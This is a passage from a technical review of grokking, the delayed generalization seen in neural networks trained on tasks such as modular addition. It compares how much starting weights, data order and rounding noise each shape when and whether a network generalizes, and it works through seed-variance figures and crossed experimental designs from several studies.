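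A random walk that found the solution by chance would not produce 8,000 passes of steady progress, and this training had no batch noise to drive such a walk. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) models grokking as Brownian motion, the random movement of particles in a fluid. That model may suit small-batch training better than training without batch noise.

The evidence against a random walk does not show that the circuit began as a lucky ticket. The steady progress from pass 1,400 onwards could have started from a partial circuit that was present at initialization or from one that training built during the first few hundred passes. Nanda and colleagues thought the lottery explanation was the most useful but suspected that chance movements also helped. Ding and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence for a head start, because changing a frequency's strength before training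 changed its chance of survival.

### How the leading frequencies survive

He et al. give a three-stage account of grokking that combines the competition between frequencies with weight decay. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on 75% of the addition table modulo 23, using a weight decay of 2.0.

During memorization, one frequency becomes dominant in each neuron, as in the single-neuron equations, while the others help fit the training examples. The network first learns the easier examples, which are pairs whose reversed version is also in the training set. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs falls to zero before it memorizes them too.

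Weight decay shrinks the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the leading one keeps growing. As each neuron gets closer to a single wave, test loss falls sharply. This stage lasts until about step 10,000.

During the slow clean-up, fitting the data has little effect on the weights, and weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. Test accuracy rises gradually towards 100%.

As in the 2023 version of the pruning experiments, the network can get many test pairs right by memorizing their reversed versions. Of about 132 test pairs, roughly 95 would have their reversed version in the training set. The delayed improvement in accuracy therefore comes mostly from the remaining 37 or so.

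During the second stage, test loss fell and weight decay removed weak frequencies while the total weight norm was still rising. The distribution of weight among frequencies therefore seems to matter more than the total norm. In norm-based accounts, by contrast, generalization comes when the total norm has fallen far enough.

In this account, the starting weights largely determine which frequency leads in each neuron, and weight decay determines how soon the others disappear. A neuron with two closely matched frequencies should take longer to settle on one, but a network with hundreds of neurons will have a similar mix of fast and slow neurons under any seed. If the time neurons take to settle determines when the network groks, a wide network's grokking time should vary little between seeds, even though the seed changes which frequency each neuron ends up with. He and colleagues did not test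 this prediction.

### How much grokking time varies between seeds

To estimate the effect of the draw, Kataria reran ten settings with five seeds each. In the median setting, the standard deviation was 8% of the average grokking time. Kataria gives a maximum of 18%, for a setting near the boundary of grokking, where weight decay is weak and some networks may not generalize in time. However, that setting is not among the ten in the study's table, and one of those ten has a standard deviation of 68% of the average. In that case, four of five networks generalized, after an average of only 350 steps. If Kataria checked accuracy every 100 steps, these figures would be consistent with times of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps.

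Kataria attributes only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time to initialization. That share depends heavily on how much the other settings vary. Kataria varied weight decay and learning rate 30-fold, width fourfold, and the fraction of data used for training from 30% to 97%. According to the fitted formula, the slowest combination of settings takes about 770 times as long to grok as the fastest.

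A variation of 8% between seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08 in log time. Its share of the total variance would be:

| Standard deviation in log time due to other settings | Share due to the seed |
|---|---|
| 0 (all runs use the same settings) | 100% |
| 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1.4 | 0.3% |

The last row is close to what the fitted formula gives for Kataria's full range of settings. A share of 1–2% would then require a typical variation between seeds of about 14–20%, so the noisier settings probably raised the estimate. The small share shows that changing weight decay 30-fold matters much more than changing the seed, but it does not show that initialization matters little once the settings are chosen.

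Kataria's seeds may also have changed the split between training and test data, not only the starting weights. The study describes the seeds as different random initializations but does not specify whether each one also drew a new split. If each did, the 1–2% includes the effect of the split, and the share due to initialization is smaller. Batch order had no effect because the study used the whole training set at every step.

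*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* kept the data split fixed and also trained on every example at each step. Apart from numerical noise, which changed some outcomes when Ootani reran the same seeds, differences between its seeds should come from the starting weights. Each network learned addition modulo 97 with five seeds:

| Network | Seeds that generalized | Delays in steps |
|---|---|---|
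| Two-layer MLP, width 256 | 4 of 5 | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 |
| Four-layer MLP, width 512 | 5 of 5 | 40,000; 42,000; 44,000; 48,000; 54,000 |
| One-layer transformer, width 512 | 5 of 5 | 30,000; 32,000; 42,000; 74,000; 76,000 |

For the four-layer MLP, the standard deviation was only 12% of the average, similar to Kataria's figure. For the transformer, it was 44%. In the two-layer MLP, one seed took about ten times as long to generalize as another, and a fifth had not generalized after 400,000 steps. The study leaves that fifth seed out of its average, which understates how much the seeds varied. The networks differ in size, optimizer, weight decay and learning rate, so the comparison does not show why some are more sensitive to their starting weights than others.

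Truong and colleagues estimate that the delay varies by about 20% between runs in one setting, close to their formula's average error. The rate at which the weights shrank, measured by κ, typically varied by 14% between runs with the same settings. Since the predicted delay is inversely proportional to κ, this could account for much of the variation. Predicting that variation before training would require a measure of the starting weights that predicts how fast they will shrink, and the formula contains no such term.

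## Separating starting weights from later training noise

In a fully repeatable run, the starting weights and the data trivially determine the result, but that doesn't always make the result predictable in practice. For example, doubling a number between 0 and 1 and keeping only the part after the decimal point, eight times over, turns 0.300 into 0.800 but 0.301 into 0.056. Someone who knows the starting number to only two decimal places cannot predict the result at all.

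A lottery-ticket account requires a simple feature of the starting weights that predicts the outcome even after small disturbances, such as a new batch order. On sparse parity, the five neurons that Edelman and colleagues retrained kept their advantage through such disturbances.

### Crossing initializations with data orders

A crossed design separates the effects of starting weights and batch order by training every initialization with every data order. Five initializations and five orders make 25 runs. The outcome of each run, such as the step at which the network generalizes, is then a sum of five parts:

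y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + e

- **μ** is the average over the whole grid.
- **aᵢ** is how far the average for initialization i, taken over all data orders, lies from μ.
- **bⱼ** is the same for data order j.
- **cᵢⱼ** is the interaction, the part that belongs to this particular pair.
- **e** is the residual, the part that changes when the experimenter trains the same pair again.

Here are two small grids of grokking times, in steps. Suppose repeating a run always gives the same time, so e is zero.

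| | Grid 1, order 1 | Grid 1, order 2 | Grid 2, order 1 | Grid 2, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Initialization B | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Both grids average 15,000 steps and vary by the same amount. In grid 1, initialization A averages 10,000 steps and B averages 20,000 with either order, so initialization explains all the variation. In grid 2, each initialization averages 15,000 steps and so does each order. All the variation comes from the interaction between initialization and order, because A takes fewer steps with order 1 and B takes fewer with order 2.

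Changing one variable at a time would give a misleading picture of grid 2. The time doubles when an experimenter keeps order 1 and changes the initialization, and also when they keep initialization A and change the order. An experimenter who made only one of these comparisons could conclude that the variable they changed explains everything.

In this model, if the data order is unknown, the best prediction from the initialization is μ + aᵢ. Any measurement of the starting weights can therefore explain, by itself, at most the share of the variance that comes from aᵢ. In grid 2 that share is zero, even though changing the starting weights changes the result under either data order.

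With only one run for each pair of starting weights and data order, an experimenter can't separate the interaction between the two from the residual. Training each pair twice solves this only if the second run can differ from the first. If the set-up repeats exactly, the experimenter has to add a small disturbance, such as a different order of summation. If this disturbance changes the grokking time as much as a new data order does, the apparent interaction is mostly sensitivity to noise.

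Whether the grid shows an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose B always takes twice as long as A, and order 2 always takes twice as long as order 1, so that A takes 10,000 and 20,000 steps and B takes 20,000 and 40,000. There is an interaction when time is measured in steps, because the gap between A and B grows from 10,000 to 20,000, but not when it is measured in logarithms, because every doubling adds the same amount. Logarithms usually suit grokking times better, since the times can differ by large factors.

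### Rounding errors that change the outcome

In Ootani's thread experiment, differences in rounding changed whether the network generalized for 49 of 300 seeds, even though rounding is about the smallest disturbance a training run can undergo. The network was Glimmer-1-Base, a small published language model with two layers and 16 values per symbol. Its developers had trained it on 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and Ootani trained it further on sums modulo 10 in batches of 16.

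The thread comparison used a weight decay of 0.01. A second comparison, with a weight decay of 0.1, ran 100 seeds on an ordinary processor and then on a graphics chip. The published totals imply these counts, where success again means reaching 70% held-out accuracy:

| Comparison | Success in both | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, then four (300 seeds) | 53 | 21 | 28 | 198 |
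| Processor, then graphics chip (100 seeds) | 76 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The graphics chip changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, but the success rate only fell from 86% to 85%. The overall rate barely changed in the thread comparison either. If the number of threads made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would occur 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of four threads runs from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. For the graphics chip, the interval includes changes of up to about ten points.

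Ootani trained one seed to completion with four threads and again with 16, and the final weights were identical to the last bit. The computer evidently split its sums the same way at both settings.

Some runs changed a lot when the thread count went from one to four. Accuracy fell from 80% to zero for seed 57 and rose from 25% to 100% for seed 132. The average change was 17 points. Other flips may have been slight, because the test set probably had only 20 sums, each worth five points. A network near the 70% threshold could cross it by getting one more sum right. When Ootani moved the threshold to 60% or 80%, the number of flips ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread comparison and from 8 to 23 in the device comparison.

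The seed still predicted the outcome fairly well in the thread comparison. Of the 74 seeds that succeeded with one thread, 72% also succeeded with four, compared with 12% of the other 226. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, about 115 seeds would have changed outcome instead of 49. In the device comparison, Ootani observed 19 changes, while unrelated outcomes would have produced about 25. That comparison had so few failures that it is hard to tell how much the seed mattered.

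These flips limit how accurate any forecast made before training can be. Such a forecast is the same for both thread counts, so it must be wrong about one of the two runs for each of the 49 flipped seeds. That is at least 49 errors in 600 runs, or 8%. Always predicting failure would be wrong in 26% of runs, so a forecast could still do much better than that.

In Ootani's first runs, changing the thread count seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics chip seemed to cut it to 45%. Both effects vanished when Ootani compared many seeds in pairs. However, rounding can have a one-sided effect in other conditions. Ootani cites Prieto and colleagues, who found that without regularization, rounding errors in the step that turns scores into probabilities can prevent grokking.

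These runs are evidence about generalization within a time limit. They all began from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show how the effect of starting weights compares with that of training noise.

### When training settles on a solution

Random noise can also help to locate the moment at which an outcome becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a method for this called instability analysis:

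1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training each copy with its own batch order and its own random alterations to the training images.
4. Move in a straight line from one copy's final weights to the other's, and measure the error along the way.

If the error rises by less than two percentage points, the network counts as stable from step k. The two copies have then ended in the same low-error region despite the different noise. Repeating the procedure for many values of k shows when stability begins. Frankle and colleagues averaged over three initializations with three runs from each:

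| Network | Task | Share of training before it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

Only the smallest network was stable from the start. For the others, two runs from the same starting weights ended so far apart that a network interpolated between them did no better than guessing. Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks, this time training each copy for the full length after the split, and got the same results.

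Stability also predicted which lottery tickets would work, as pruned networks matched the full ones only when they were stable. When Frankle and colleagues reset heavily pruned networks to their starting weights, LeNet came within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's accuracy, while the other four networks fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short under standard settings. In the larger networks, a working ticket therefore depended on the first part of training as well as on the starting weights.

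Many grokking experiments have no batch order to vary, so the method of Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, would suit them better. The researchers made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one very slightly, and trained both on exactly the same batches. On CIFAR-10, changing a single starting weight in a ResNet-20 sent the copies to different low-error regions. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, separating the copies took a change about a tenth the size of the starting weights.

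Networks were more stable when they were wider or shallower, or when they were trained with larger batches or slower learning-rate warmup. Weight decay and the Adam optimizer made training less stable. Most grokking experiments use weight decay with Adam or a similar optimizer, so early training may be particularly sensitive in them, although Kwok and colleagues did not train networks that grok.

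Copies that end in different regions may still have reached the same solution, with their neurons in a different order. Averaging the weights of two such copies would then mix different neurons together, and the error would be high. Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of their image networks to match, but this did not lower the error between the networks, which suggests that they had reached different solutions.

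On modular addition, comparing the copies' frequencies and grokking times directly would be more informative, because the two might become fixed at different points in training. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the five final frequencies were already gaining influence by pass 1,400, thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. Copies made at that point might keep the same frequencies but generalize at different times.

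### Comparing starting weights with data order

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognize valid strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training examples. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, so a network's answers on strings like it show which rule it has learned.

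Li and colleagues crossed five initializations with three data orders in each of 18 settings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings, but changing either the initialization or the data order often moved accuracy on the ambiguous strings by more than ten points, and occasionally by more than 90. The spread was similar for both, so Li and colleagues conclude that the two are equally influential.

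Grid 2 above would lead to the same conclusion, since changing either variable there shifts the result by 10,000 steps. Two variables can therefore have equal influence even if neither predicts anything alone. Li and colleagues compared ranges and did not estimate the interaction, but they have published all 270 models, so another researcher could estimate it.

This experiment is mostly about which rule a network learns, not grokking. The two overlap somewhat, because the networks that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the ordinary strings.

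Experiments can separate the effects of different sources of randomness by varying each source alone and then all of them together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports such a comparison for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

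Squaring these standard deviations gives variances of 5.8, 5.2 and 6.7 (in units of 0.00001), which, unlike standard deviations, can be split into shares that add up. Fixing the initialization lowers the variance from 6.7 to 5.2, so the initialization alone accounts for about 23% of it. By the same reasoning, the data order alone accounts for about 14%. The remaining 63% is interaction and residual noise, which appears in full whichever variable the experimenter changes. These shares are very rough, because with only five models per condition each variance has a standard error of about 70%. But they show how two variables can look almost equally important when most of the variation comes from neither alone.

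The residual can be very small. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred image generators and scored them by how closely their pictures matched real ones as a set. The standard deviation of the score was:

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Rounding only | 0.047 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Initialization | 0.294 |
| Random noise that the training method adds at every step | 0.336 |
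| All three random draws | 0.438 |

Rounding moved the final weights by 5 to 6% of their norm but accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the score, so networks whose weights differ this much can still perform alike. How much training noise matters depends on the outcome that researchers measure. A score based on 50,000 pictures changes gradually, whereas Ootani recorded success or failure on a task where accuracy jumps.

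The variances from changing each of the three draws separately add up to 29% more than the variance from changing all three together. Rounding is far too small to explain the excess, which may come from interactions between the draws. It could also be chance, because Dufour and colleagues used 25 networks in the fully varied condition, which gives that variance alone a standard error of about 30%.

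Older comparisons on image recognition disagree. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, lists two studies in which initialization had the larger effect on how much networks' predictions differ, and one in which data order did. Jordan also repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment of changing a single bit of the starting weights, and found that this could produce the full amount of disagreement between runs, depending on how long training lasted. When any disturbance produces all the variation, the sources can't be usefully ranked by how much they contribute.

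Some networks look lucky only because of which examples are in the test set. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. This effect is less of a problem for modular addition when researchers test on every pair left out of training, but it matters when they test on only 20 sums.

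None of these language and image experiments involved grokking.

### A ten-by-ten grid

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small transformers with every combination of ten initializations and ten data orders. The models first learned from statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning then taught them to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples combined the two groups.

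Among 278 networks that differed only in their first-stage seed, test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, though their losses at the end of the first stage were all within 5% of one another. To find out whether the starting weights or the data order accounted for a seed's high accuracy, Yang and Park took ten seeds, paired each one's initialization with the data order of every other, and trained all 90 combinations in full.

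A seed's original score did not predict how well its initialization or data order performed when paired with those of other seeds. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialization with the other nine data orders was −0.12. The correlation between the original score and the average score of its data order with the other nine initializations was 0.02. The best of the ten seeds had originally scored about 41%, but its initialization averaged 15% with other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with other initializations. The best new combination scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored only 30% and 25%.

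The recombined networks, which reused a lucky seed's starting weights, did about as well as networks from entirely new seeds. Of the 90 recombined networks, 14 (16%) scored above 20.5%, the level that Yang and Park treat as evidence of real generalization, compared with 62 of 278 (22%) in the original set.

With only ten seeds, though, the 95% confidence interval around −0.12 runs from about −0.70 to 0.55. A single original score is a noisy guide to an initialization's average, so if initialization alone accounted for 20% of the variance, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37, which is inside that interval. The result makes it unlikely that starting weights alone explain half of the variation, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Estimating the variance components from all 100 scores would make better use of the data than these two correlations.

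Yang and Park interpret the grid as evidence of an interaction, but note that each cell contains only one first-stage run. Some of the variation must be residual noise. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each with different data orders, about 26% of the variance came from the fine-tuning. Repeating the first stage with the same initialization and order would show how much more comes from noise in that stage.

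The grid measures generalization after fine-tuning, where there was no memorization phase followed by a late jump in test accuracy. It shows that a seed can give good results without especially good starting weights, but how much starting weights matter relative to later training noise could be different on modular addition.

### Example order on modular addition

No published study appears to have trained every initialization with every data order on modular addition. The closest is by LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, who kept the starting weights and training examples fixed and changed only the order of the examples. A two-layer transformer learned addition modulo 9,973 from 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of the table, in batches of 256:

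| Order of the examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 487 |
| One random order, the same in every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 659 |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer, the same in every epoch | Chance accuracy after 5,000 epochs |

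The network that saw its training examples in a new order every epoch memorized all of them, but the network that saw them sorted by answer did not even memorize the full set.

Order matters because each training step changes the gradient for the next. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the error on two batches and η is the learning rate, training on A changes the gradient for B to about

g_B − η · H_B · g_A

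where H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose there is a single weight w, with error w²/2 on batch A and 3(w − 1)²/2 on batch B. Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.1, training on A and then B gives 0.93, while B and then A gives 0.90. With a new order in every epoch, such differences point in varying directions and largely cancel. A fixed order repeats them, so they can accumulate.

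In this experiment, the order of the examples also determined which frequency led. With the first order in the table, frequency 101 was the strongest in the embedding by the third epoch. That is close to 9,973 divided by the sorting interval of 99, which is about 100.7. The same frequency led with all six seeds that LeDoux tried, even though each seed changed both the starting weights and the training set. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation, since 4,986 frequencies were available. With the repeated random order, frequency 2,205 led at first, and frequency 3,234 later overtook it.

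One of the six seeds stalled at 20 to 25% test accuracy, even though frequency 101 led in that run too. LeDoux suspects unfavourable starting weights, but the training set had also changed. If LeDoux is right, the order determined which frequency led, while the starting weights affected whether the network could complete the solution.

The effect was much smaller in a more typical setting. With p = 97 and 26.5% of the table used for training, networks also generalized with a new random order in every epoch, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster, on a single seed. In the successful runs at p = 9,973, training accuracy reached 90% around epoch 140, but test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux argues that this delay differs from ordinary grokking because the network was building waves from the first few epochs instead of replacing a memorized solution.

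These experiments do not cover every combination of initialization, training set and data order. The four data orders shared one initialization, and the six-seed test changed the initialization and the training set together. In other studies of modular addition, Ding and colleagues redrew the data and the other layers' starting weights together, and Kataria's full-batch runs had no data order to compare.

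A full grid would be practical with small networks. Ten initializations, ten data orders and two rounding conditions make 200 runs, compared with the 600 in Ootani's thread experiment. If each training step used the full set, ten data splits could replace the ten orders. The analysis would need to treat runs that had not generalized by the deadline as unfinished. It would also need to record each network's frequencies as well as its grokking time, since starting weights might predict one much better than the other.
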